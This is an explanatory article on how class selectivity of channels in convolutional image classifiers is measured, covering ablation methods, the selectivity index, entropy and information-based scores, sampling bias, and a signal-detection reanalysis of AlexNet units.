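# Class selectivity of channels in convolutional networks: how it is measured and what it shows about learned features

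## What a channel is, and what it means to remove one

Class selectivity is the tendency of a component inside an image classifier to respond more strongly to images of some classes than others. The classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers and output a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the numbers in the layers, called weights, until the probabilities agree with the labels on a large set of example images. The labels apply only to the final output, so training doesn't specify what an inner component should detect. Even so, researchers find components in trained networks that respond mostly to beds, waterfalls or dog heads, and since 2018 they have disagreed about how much the networks' accuracy depends on these components. They usually examine components called channels.

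### From filter to channel

A convolutional layer consists of filters (or kernels), which are small grids of weights, often 3 × 3. In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) describe how each filter slides across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products to get one number of the output. Because the weights are the same at every position, the output is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image and how strongly. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one step at a time over a 5 × 5 input has nine possible positions, so its map is 3 × 3. In general, an input of width i, a filter of width k, a border of p zeros on each side and a step of s give a map of width ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1.

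Most inputs have depth as well as height and width. A colour image is three grids (red, green and blue), and a later layer receives one grid from every filter of the layer before it. Each filter has a separate slice of weights for each incoming grid, and the layer adds the slices' results position by position to make a single map. A layer with 64 incoming grids and 128 filters of size 3 × 3 therefore produces 128 maps, each computed using 64 × 9 = 576 weights and, usually, a constant called the bias.

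A channel is the output map of one filter, and the numbers in it are activations. Papers on the subject also call a channel a "unit", "neuron" or "feature map". A typical network has a few dozen channels in its first layers and several hundred in its last. For example, the 11-layer network that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained at DeepMind for *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018) goes from 64 channels to 512.

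Two more operations usually follow before the next layer receives the map. The first is batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to make training faster. Training proceeds in small batches of images. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the mean μ of the channel's values in the batch and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

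y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here σ² is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other weights, one pair per channel. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the mean and variance are computed over all locations in the map as well as all images, so a batch of 32 images with 16 × 16 maps supplies 8,192 values per channel. After training, μ and σ² are fixed at values estimated from the training data, and the operation reduces to one multiplication and one addition.

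The second operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so it makes sense to average them over a class and compare the averages as amounts. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore measure each channel's response after the ReLU. The ReLU can also make a channel exactly zero over most of an image, or for most images. A channel that is zero for every image is called a dead channel.

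### From channel to class

Many networks shrink the maps between convolutional layers by pooling, which replaces each small window of a map with its average or maximum. When the window covers the whole map, average pooling leaves one number per channel. Selectivity studies average every channel they score this way, whether or not the network itself does. Averaging discards position, and it can give the same value for a strong local response and a weak widespread one. For example, a 7 × 7 map with a single activation of 49 and zeros elsewhere has the same average, 1, as a map with 1 everywhere.

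The last layer turns these numbers into a decision. In a residual network, or ResNet (a family of deep networks with shortcuts that add a layer's input to a later layer's output), the classifier takes the spatial average a_c of each channel c in the final convolutional stage and computes a score for every class k:

z_k = b_k + Σ_c w_{k,c} · a_c

The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The weight w_{k,c} is how much channel c raises or lowers the score of class k per unit of activation. AlexNet, the 2012 network used in many of the experiments, has two more fully connected layers between its last convolutional layer, the fifth, and the classifier, so a channel's effect on a class score is harder to trace. Training rewards each classifier output for responding to one class, which makes these outputs class-selective by definition, so Leavitt and Morcos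 leave that layer out of their measurements.

### One channel as a direction

If a layer has 512 channels and each is averaged over its map, an image produces 512 numbers. These can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional activation space, with one axis per channel. Morcos and colleagues use the term "single direction" for the activation of one channel or of a linear combination of channels. Ablating a channel tests the simplest kind of direction, one that lies along an axis. A weighted mix, such as 0.6 times channel 3 plus 0.8 times channel 40, is also a direction, and an experimenter can measure in the same way how strongly an image activates it.

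The axes may not deserve special attention. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated single units, did the same for random combinations of units, and found that both sets looked equally coherent. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. But they judged coherence by eye, from the top few images for each direction, and similarity among those images is weak evidence of how a direction responds to other images.

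The architecture also gives a reason to expect the channel axes to differ from other directions. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls them a "privileged basis" because the activation function treats them differently. For example, with two channels, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the point is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Applying ReLU along the channel axes therefore gives a different result from applying it along rotated ones. Training can take advantage of this difference but need not, and a feature can still lie across several channels.

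Experimenters have two ways to test directions that combine channels. Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all channels at once, scaled to each channel's variance, which disturbs the network along random directions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, rotated the activation space at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. This removes exactly one combined direction, so the effect can be compared directly with that of removing one channel.

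This question is still debated. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single neurons are the interpretable building blocks of a network, against the view that networks routinely represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Part of the case rests on InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After changing the architecture but keeping the model size and training data the same, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and whether a neuron is easy to interpret is a separate question from whether the network needs it.

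### Removing a channel

Ablating a channel means fixing its output at a value that doesn't depend on the image, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and measuring how much worse the network performs. The usual measure is accuracy on images not used in training, either over all classes or for each class separately.

The most common fixed value is zero. Morcos and colleagues clamp the whole map to zero after the network has computed it, while Zhou and colleagues set the filter's weights and bias to zero. The two methods have the same effect if a ReLU directly follows the convolution. With batch normalisation in between, the effects may differ, because the formula above turns a constant zero into β − γμ/√(σ² + ε). The ReLU then outputs zero only if that value is zero or less, which the experimenter can ensure by setting γ and β to zero too.

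The main alternative to zero ablation is mean ablation, which fixes the channel at its mean activation. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, a study of fully connected networks, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out that fixing a neuron at any constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. If neuron j feeds neuron k through weight w and has mean activation ā, mean ablation adds w · ā to the bias of k, while zero ablation leaves it unchanged.

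Morcos and colleagues found that setting a channel to zero did less damage in convolutional networks than setting it to its mean, even though the mean preserves the next layer's average input. They therefore used zero in all their experiments. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this result in general. In their networks, the better choice varied with the activation function, the regularisation during training and the order of removal. Zero may have worked better in convolutional networks because many channels output zero most of the time. If a channel outputs 0 for 95 images in a hundred and 10 for the other five, its mean is 0.5, which it never outputs for any real image, while 0 is its usual output.

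Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the general form of this problem. Replacing a component's value can do damage by deleting information about the input or by "spoofing", which means feeding later layers false or contradictory information. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component was contributing. They therefore search for the constant that does the least damage, and they prove that no other replacement independent of the input can do less on average. In GPT-2 small, a language model, the damage under this optimal ablation was, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation, and 17.7% of that under resampling, which substitutes the component's value on another randomly chosen input. So most of the damage from zeroing a typical component in that model came from spoofing.

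I would not carry those percentages over to image classifiers.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, removes components in its main experiments by setting their outputs to zero. It calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats the experiments with the mean as a check. This warning also applies to ReLU channels, although zero is a natural resting value for them. The components in the study were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, whose outputs can take either sign.

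Redundancy, by contrast, makes single ablations understate what a channel does. Amjad and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two neurons have identical outputs. If either is removed, the other still carries the information, but removing both could be disastrous. Removing channels in groups could address this, but *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) notes that the computation required grows quickly. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples.

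Cumulative ablation avoids most of that computation by following a single sequence. The experimenter puts the channels in order, removes them one at a time without restoring any, and records the accuracy at each step. The accuracy curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance if the sequence removes every channel in a layer and no shortcut bypasses that layer. The order may be random, or it may follow a score such as selectivity, in which case a random order serves as the comparison. Zhou and colleagues also use a greedy order, which at each step removes whichever remaining channel most reduces the accuracy on one chosen class. This requires many more trials, with 5,075 needed for the first ten removals from a layer of 512 channels.

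Leavitt and Morcos stress that no form of ablation shows how a network would have performed if it had never learned the channel. Training adjusted every other weight with the channel present, so even if removing it causes a large loss, a network trained without such a channel might have done just as well.

### What a channel responds to, and what the network does with it

A selectivity score describes which images make a channel active, while ablation tests how that activity affects the network's answer. The ResNet formula separates the two, since a_c depends on the image and w_{k,c} does not. A channel might be active almost only for photographs of cows but have weights near zero for every class, so that its activity has almost no effect on the class scores. Or it might respond to grass, and so to cows among other things, but be useful mainly because it lowers the score for "goldfish".

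*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes the same separation for language models. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

The practice of scoring single components by their preferences comes from neuroscience. Morcos and colleagues modelled their index, which compares a channel's mean response to its favourite class with its mean response to the others, on those that neuroscientists use for single cells. They cite work by Russell De Valois, William Yund and Norva Hepler (1982) on the orientation and direction selectivity of cells in the visual cortex of macaques, and by Kenneth Britten and colleagues (1992), who compared the responses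 of neurons to visual motion with perceptual performance. In a classifier the list of classes takes the place of the list of stimuli, and the choice of dataset therefore decides what a channel can be selective for. Four datasets recur:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes.
- Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.
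- ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 object classes.
- Places365 has 365 classes of scene, such as bedrooms and youth hostels; Zhou and colleagues trained on 1.6 million of its images.

An artificial network is easier to study than a macaque's brain because an experimenter can record every channel on every image, then switch off any channel and run the same images again. This directly tests whether the network depends on a channel that fires mainly for one class.

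## Computing a channel's class selectivity score

Most class selectivity scores start from the channel's average response to each class. They differ in how they combine these averages, so the same channel can look almost unselective on one score and highly selective on another.

### From activations to class shares

The calculation needs a trained network, a set of labelled images and a channel to score. For each image x, the experimenter runs the network and averages the channel's activation map after the ReLU to get one number, a(x). Repeating this for every channel in a layer gives a table with a column for each image and a row for each channel. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) presents a visualisation tool that displays such a table as a heat map, with the images grouped by class. A channel that detects something typical of a class appears as a dark stripe across that class's columns. If the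 channel also separates the class from the others, the stripe appears only in that group.

The next step is to average within each class. The class mean of class k is

μ_k = (sum of a(x) over the images of class k) / (number of images of class k)

Morcos and colleagues compute class means on test images. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) also computes them for networks trained without labels, using labels only to sort the test images by class.

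Dividing each class mean by the sum of all of them gives the class shares:

p_k = μ_k / (μ_1 + μ_2 + … + μ_{N_c})

where N_c is the number of classes. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute shares this way for the 224 filters of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and later use them to choose filters to switch off. One first-layer filter has an average activation of 0.128, and its highest class means are 0.154 for automobiles, 0.142 for frogs and 0.138 for trucks. The classes are equal in size, so the ten means add up to 1.28 and the automobile share is 0.154/1.28 = 0.12.

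That is only a little above 0.10, the share each class would have if the filter responded equally to all ten. Because the shares of the N_c classes add up to 1, the largest share, or top share m, is always at least 1/N_c, and it equals 1/N_c only when all the shares are equal. This uniform baseline is 0.1 for CIFAR-10, 0.005 for Tiny ImageNet, about 0.0027 for Places365 and 0.001 for ImageNet. A top share of 0.1 is therefore the lowest possible on CIFAR-10 but a hundred times the baseline on ImageNet.

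There are two simple ways to take the baseline into account:

- The excess over baseline is m − 1/N_c. It runs from 0 to 1 − 1/N_c, and dividing it by that maximum gives (N_c·m − 1)/(N_c − 1), which runs from 0 to 1.
- The ratio to baseline is N_c·m, which runs from 1 to N_c.

For the CIFAR-10 filter, the excess is 0.02 and the ratio is 1.2. The ratio is easier to interpret when there are many classes. On ImageNet, a top share of 0.01 is an excess of only 0.009, but it is ten times the share each class would have if the channel responded equally to all of them.

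### The selectivity index and the entropy score

The selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues compares the largest class mean, μ_max, with the average of the other N_c − 1 class means, μ_rest:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if all the class means are equal and 1 if the channel responds to only one class. It depends only on the ratio r = μ_max/μ_rest, since dividing the numerator and denominator by μ_rest gives (r − 1)/(r + 1). At an index of 0.33, the highest class mean is twice the average of the others. The ratio is 3 at an index of 0.5 and 19 at 0.9, so near 1 a small increase in the index reflects a large increase in the ratio.

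The index can also be written in terms of the top share. Let S be the sum of the class means. Then μ_max = m·S, and the remaining (1 − m)·S is spread over N_c − 1 classes, so μ_rest = (1 − m)·S/(N_c − 1). After substituting both into the formula, S cancels, and multiplying top and bottom by N_c − 1 gives

SI = ((N_c − 1)·m − (1 − m)) / ((N_c − 1)·m + (1 − m)) = (N_c·m − 1) / ((N_c − 2)·m + 1)

The numerator is the ratio to baseline minus 1. For a fixed number of classes, the index rises whenever m rises, so the top share, excess, ratio and index all rank a network's channels in the same order. The choice among them matters when results come from datasets with different numbers of classes. Solving for m gives m = (1 + SI)/(N_c − (N_c − 2)·SI), so an index of 0.5 corresponds to a top share of 0.25 with ten classes and 0.003 with a thousand.

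The entropy score can order channels differently, because it takes every share into account. The entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, is largest when they are all equal, in which case it is log N_c. A class with zero share adds nothing to the sum. The score, which Chouman and colleagues use, is

E = 1 − H / log N_c

It is 0 for equal shares and 1 if a single class has the whole response.

For example, a channel might have a mean activation of 2 for one class and 1 for each of nine others. The means add up to 11, so the top share is 2/11 = 0.18. The index is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.33. The entropy, in natural logarithms, is log 11 − (2/11)·log 2 = 2.272. The maximum is log 10 = 2.303, so the entropy score is only 1 − 2.272/2.303 = 0.013.

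A channel that responds equally to 100 of 1,000 classes and not at all to the other 900 has a top share of 0.01. If one of the 100 is taken as the top class, 99 of the remaining 999 classes have the same mean and 900 have a mean of zero. Their average is therefore 99/999 = 0.099 of the top mean, which gives an index of 0.82. The entropy is log 100, which is two thirds of log 1,000, so the entropy score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

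| Class means | Top share | Ratio to baseline | Index | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes: one at 2, nine at 1 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| 10 classes: five at 1, five at 0 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 classes: one at 2, 999 at 1 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 classes: 100 at 1, 900 at 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The channels in the first two rows have similar top shares and indices, but one responds to every class with a mild preference for one of them, while the other splits the classes cleanly in half. Only the entropy score clearly separates the two channels.

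The last row shows that a high index need not point to a single class. The channel would score 0.82 for any of its hundred classes, but its activation doesn't distinguish between them. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) computed a version of the index for units in AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using each unit's best class and then its second-best class. The averages were 0.491 and 0.464 in the fifth convolutional layer, and 0.848 and 0.831 in the second fully connected layer. One unit in that second layer scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw".

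Published scores are also worth checking against their formulas. Chouman and colleagues list a selectivity of 0.16 for the first-layer filter described above. The class means they report for it give an index of 0.10 and an entropy score of at most 0.03, so the 0.16 must come from a different calculation.

### Scores that use more than the class means

A class mean discards the spread of responses within the class. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a channel outputs 1 for every image in A, 0 for half the images in B, and 2 for the other half. Both class means are 1, so the index and the entropy score are 0, even though the channel's output always identifies the class.

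*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that processes images and text, uses an entropy score that would detect this. The study sorts a neuron's responses into bins and calculates the probability of each class in each bin. It then averages the entropy of these probabilities over the bins, giving fuller bins more weight, divides the average by its maximum and subtracts the result from one. In the example, each bin contains only one class, so the score is 1. The score also has a sign that shows whether the neuron favours the class of interest.

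Morcos and colleagues knew that their index gives a low score to a channel with a little information about every class, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much the channel's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. But mutual information has the opposite bias. For example, with 1,000 equally common classes, a channel that is on for one class and off for the rest has a mutual information of only 0.011 bits, because it is nearly always off, and being off rules out only one class. A channel that is on for 100 classes has 0.47 bits, and one that is on for 500 has 1 bit. The index would rank these three channels in the reverse order.

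Amjad and colleagues propose a compromise in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), a retitled version of their paper. For each class, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the neuron's output distribution within that class from its distribution over all images, and they take the largest value. The same three on-off channels score 10.0, 3.3 and 1 bits, so the channel that singles out one class ranks highest. A channel that separates a set of classes from the rest still gets credit.

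Selectivity can also be measured by how often a neuron is active for each class, ignoring how strongly. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) do this for an audio model in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*. They turn each neuron's frequencies across sound classes into shares and compute the entropy, so a low value marks a class-specific neuron. This method would reveal little in a network whose channels are almost always active. In the ResNet18 that Leavitt and Morcos trained on Tiny ImageNet, almost every channel gives a non-zero response to almost every image, so each class's share would be close to 1/200 even for a channel that responds much more strongly to one class.

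### Changes in the score without a change in the channel

Multiplying a channel's activations by a positive constant leaves the shares, the index and the entropy score unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. If each mean in the first example rises by 1, giving one mean of 3 and nine of 2, the index falls from 0.33 to 0.2, the top share from 0.18 to 0.14 and the entropy score from 0.013 to 0.004. The channel still separates the classes as well as before, and adjusting the next layer's biases could cancel the change, apart from effects at the edges of the map. Gale and colleagues used artificial data to construct an extreme case in which all ten classes produce high activations and those of one class are 0.1 above the rest. The images that activate the channel most all belong to that class, but the index is only 0.06.

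Some scores avoid the problem. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) divides the difference between two means by the sum of the two standard deviations. Adding a constant shifts both means equally and doesn't change the standard deviations, so the score stays the same. Unlike the index, this score also accounts for overlap. With means of 2 and 1, the score is 1 if both standard deviations are 0.5, but 0.25 if both are 2.

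*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) instead rescales each neuron's average responses to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This removes the constant but can magnify a trivial preference. If one class mean were 1.01 and the other nine were 1, rescaling the class means would give one 1 and nine 0s, so the index would be 1.

A third approach subtracts the average over classes. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does this for relevance scores, which estimate how much a unit contributes to each class output. It subtracts the average because the part common to all classes does not distinguish between them.

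**Signed activations.** The index assumes that activations are never negative. If the top class has a mean of 1 and the rest average −0.9, the formula gives 1.9/0.1 = 19, although the maximum should be 1. When Leavitt and Morcos used a leaky ReLU, which allows some negative values, they first subtracted each channel's minimum activation. This makes the index depend on one extreme image. If the two means are 0.5 and 0, a minimum of −1 shifts them to 1.5 and 1 and gives an index of 0.2, while a minimum of −4 gives 0.06. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses absolute values in the denominator because activations in CLIP, a family of image models, can be negative. It also compares the top class with the mean over all classes, not just the others. But if the denominator adds the two absolute values, any two means with opposite signs give a score of exactly 1, however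 small the difference between them.

A channel's selectivity index depends on how each activation map is reduced to a single number. Suppose a channel produces a 7 × 7 map with a single nonzero activation of 49 for every image of class A, and a map filled with 1s for every image of class B. Both maps have a mean of 1, so using the mean gives an index of 0. The maximum gives values of 49 and 1, and an index of 0.96 in favour of A. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, gives 49 and 7, and an index of 0.75. The mean of the squared activations gives 49 and 1, so the index is again 0.96. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) describes both this mean of squares and the average magnitude as ways to measure how strongly a group of channels responds, in networks whose training ties channels to classes. Averages suit channels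 that respond across much of the image, while the maximum suits channels that detect small objects but is more sensitive to a single stray activation.

For the classes other than the top one, Morcos and colleagues average the class means, so each class counts equally, while Gale and colleagues average over all the images, so larger classes count for more. Suppose the top class has a mean of 4, a second class has 900 images and a mean of 2, and a third has 100 images and a mean of 0. Averaging the second and third class means gives 1 and an index of 0.6. Averaging their thousand images gives 1.8 and an index of 0.38. The two methods agree when all the classes other than the top one are the same size. Gale and colleagues kept only the images that AlexNet classified correctly, 721,536 of about 1.3 million, so in their data a class that the network recognises well also counts for more.

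**Coarse and fine labels.** If the hundred classes in the second worked example were all dog breeds, merging them into one "dog" class would raise the top share, the index and the entropy score to 1. Merging can also hide a preference. A channel with a mean of 2 for one of 1,000 classes and 1 for the rest has an index of 0.33. If the classes are merged into ten groups of 100, the favoured group's mean is 1.01 and the index drops to 0.005. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* uses both levels, scoring a neuron by how well it separates a subclass from the other images in the same superclass.

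**Dead channels.** The class means of a dead channel are all zero, so its shares and its index are 0/0. Morcos and colleagues count the index as 0, and Leavitt and Morcos get the same result by adding 0.0000001 to the denominator. A score of 0 makes a dead channel look perfectly unselective and lowers the layer's average. If a layer has 400 live channels with an average index of 0.5 and 112 dead ones, including the dead ones lowers the average to 0.39. Kawamura and colleagues discard the least active 5% of neurons before selecting class-specific ones, which also removes neurons that respond too rarely to score reliably.

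### Too few images per class

In practice, even a channel with no class preference will have a top share above 1/N_c. Each class mean is measured on a limited sample of images, so the means differ by chance, and the top share is computed from the largest. The top share can never fall below 1/N_c, so averaging over channels does not cancel out these errors.

The size of the effect depends on how much the channel's response varies from image to image. If the standard deviation equals the mean, class means computed from n images each scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1/√n times that value. If the scatter is roughly normal, the largest of ten class means lies on average 1.54 of these standard deviations above the true value, and the largest of 200 lies 2.75 above it. The table applies this calculation to the image sets that Leavitt and Morcos used. They computed the index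 on the full test set for their reported results and on each training batch when using it to steer training.

| Image set | Images per class | Baseline 1/N_c | Expected top share | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test set | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, batch of 256 | about 26 | 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet, test set | 50 | 0.005 | 0.0069 | 0.16 |
| Tiny ImageNet, batch of 4,096 | about 20 | 0.005 | 0.0080 | 0.23 |

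These values are for a channel with no class preference. A channel that varies less would score lower. The first-layer filter of Chouman and colleagues has a mean of 0.128 and a standard deviation of 0.048. A channel with that much variation would reach an index of about 0.06 in a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images.

Channels that rarely respond score much higher by chance. A channel that fires with the same strength for a random 1% of images would fire for about 100 of the 10,000 images in the Tiny ImageNet test set, or one for every two classes. The class with the most would probably have three by luck. The top share would then be 0.03, six times the baseline, and the index would be 0.72. At the extreme, as Gale and colleagues point out, a unit that responds to a single image has an index of 1, the same as a unit that responds strongly to every image of one class and to nothing else.

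Shuffled labels provide a fairer baseline than 1/N_c. The experimenter keeps the channel's recorded activations, randomly reassigns the labels among the images so that every class keeps its size, and computes the score again. The network is not retrained on the shuffled labels. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores the channel would get if its activations were unrelated to class. For the channel that fires at random, the shuffled scores would also be around 0.72, so the original score is no evidence of selectivity. A channel with an index of 0.3 and shuffled scores around 0.03 would have a real class preference.

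The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 5,000 shuffles, the minimum is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002, which occurs when no shuffle reaches the original score. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports this value for a related comparison in small fully connected networks. Its baseline gives the neurons' weights random directions instead of shuffling labels, and preserves how the weights' total size is divided among blocks of inputs. In one experiment, 75% of active neurons scored at least 0.9 on the paper's measure of specialisation after training, while none did with random directions.

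A check that needs less computation is to split the images in two, find the class with the largest share on one half, and measure that class's share on the other. For an unselective channel, this second share is as likely to fall a little below 1/N_c as above it, so the upward bias largely disappears.

### An index based on the most exciting images

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, use only the images that excite a neuron most. They take the N image patches with the highest activations and divide each activation by the neuron's maximum to get a weight between 0 and 1. The relative frequency f of a class is the sum of the weights of its patches divided by the sum of all N weights. They then count the smallest number of classes, M, whose frequencies together reach a chosen threshold, and define

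γ = (N − M) / (N − 1)

If all the patches come from one class, M is 1 and γ is 1. If every patch comes from a different class and the threshold is 1, M equals N and γ is 0. (In their paper, N_c is the number of patches belonging to class c, not the number of classes.)

In their experiments with VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, they set N to 100 and the threshold to 1. With that threshold, the weights don't affect M, which is the number of different classes among the top 100 patches. More than half of the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer had an index above 0.6, so each one's top 100 patches came from at most 40 of the 1,000 classes.

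With a threshold of 1, a class with a single patch adds as much to M as a class with many. If 51 of a neuron's 100 patches show ladybirds and the other 49 come from 49 different classes, M is 50 and γ is 0.51. A neuron with two patches from each of 50 classes gets the same score, although no class dominates its patches. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives the two neurons different scores. If all the weights are equal, M falls to 1 for the ladybird neuron, giving γ = 1, and to 25 for the other, giving γ = 0.76.

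With a threshold of 1, γ depends only on which 100 patches activate the neuron most, so adding a constant to every activation does not change it, and negative activations cause no problems. A neuron could therefore respond almost as strongly to thousands of images from other classes and still have an index of 1.

The index's chance level depends heavily on the number of classes. A hundred patches drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes would come from about 95 different classes, which gives γ = 0.05. The channel that responds equally to 100 of the 1,000 classes would have patches from about 63 of them and score 0.37. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so M can't be more than 10, and even a completely unselective neuron would score at least 0.91 with the same settings.

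## What high and low scores say: the signal-detection test on AlexNet

A channel is a detector for a class if strong activity shows that the class is present and weak activity shows that it is absent. A channel with an index of 0.9 may not meet this definition. Gale and colleagues tested whether AlexNet contains detectors, using measures from signal detection theory, which deals with how well a noisy signal separates one kind of event from all others.

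They scored 233 of the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer (fc6), and 2,239 of the 4,096 in the second (fc7). A fully connected unit outputs one number per image, so it has no map to average. Their 721,536 test images are only those that AlexNet classified correctly, which should make the units look more selective than they would on all images.

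### Four scores for the same unit

- The selectivity index, which they call CCMAS, is the version that averages over all images outside the top class.
- Precision is the largest share of the unit's 60 most active images that comes from a single class. Bolei Zhou and others had used a similar measure in 2015, with people judging what the 60 images had in common, and had called any unit above 0.75 an object detector.
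- Recall at perfect precision starts from the unit's most active image. It is the fraction of that image's class that activates the unit more than any image from any other class does.
- Maximum informedness is the best separation that any threshold achieves for any class.

For a given class and threshold, the last measure uses the formula

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of the class's images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images below it. Informedness is therefore the share of the class's images above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. It is 1 if the threshold separates the class perfectly and 0 if the same share of both groups is above it.

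A unit with a recall of 1 at perfect precision would be a perfect detector, sometimes called a "grandmother cell". Jeffrey Bowers, one of the paper's authors, and others had found such units in small recurrent networks trained to hold several words in short-term memory. AlexNet had none, and its best unit had a recall of only 0.08 at perfect precision.

Which units counted as selective also depended on the measure. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across units, the index correlated with precision at 0.38 and with maximum informedness at 0.14. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, was in fc7, and only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most came from its top class.

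An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, and a unit outputs 10 for every image of class A. For the other classes, it outputs 30 for one image in a hundred and 0 for the rest. Its mean output for the other classes is 0.3, so the index is 9.7/10.3 = 0.94. But 9,990 images from other classes activate the unit more than any image of class A, so none of the top 60 images belongs to A. All images of class A and 1% of the others exceed a threshold of 5, which gives an informedness of 0.99, but 91% of the images above the threshold come from other classes.

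### The supposed butterfly detector

Unit 1199 of fc6 scores high on both the index and precision. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, for a precision of 0.98, and its index is about 0.92. By the 2015 criterion it is a butterfly detector. However, its activations for the 1,241 Monarch butterfly images in the data range from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39.2, and 72 of those images produce an activation of exactly 0.

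Gale and colleagues also point out that only 59 of the 1,241 butterflies are above the top-60 threshold, a recall of 0.05. This is a limitation of the precision measure more than a fault in the unit. Only 60 images can be above that threshold, so even a perfect detector would have a recall of 60/1,241, which also rounds to 0.05. Top-60 precision doesn't depend on where the other 95% of the butterflies rank below the threshold. When they used the top 100 images instead, precision fell to 0.95, so butterflies made up 36 of the 40 images ranked 61st to 100th, or 90%.

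The index is high mainly because the unit outputs zero for 596,734 images, or 83% of the total. An index of 0.92 means that the mean activation for butterflies is 24 times the mean for other images, which must therefore be about 1.6. That mean is low because most of the other images contribute zeros. The non-butterflies that do activate the unit have a mean activation of about 10, a quarter of the butterfly mean. There are more than 120,000 of them, compared with 1,169 butterflies that activate the unit, so a threshold low enough to catch most of the butterflies also lets in many other images.

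### Why false alarms outnumber butterflies

The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82. The highest value in AlexNet is 0.91, for another unit that prefers Monarch butterflies. Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm figure above 99% for both units at the best threshold.

That figure is impossible under the definition in their methods, where the false-alarm rate is the proportion of images from other classes that are above the threshold. Informedness is recall minus this proportion, and recall can't exceed 1, so with an informedness of 0.91 the false-alarm rate can't exceed 0.09. In their results, they use the term for the proportion of images above the threshold that come from other classes, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. Their false-alarm rate of 0.02 for the top-60 threshold confirms this, because it is 1/60 rounded, whereas the definition in the methods would give 1/720,295.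 In Gale and colleagues' accepted manuscript, the label on the relevant plot is "False alarm proportion", which fits the second meaning better.

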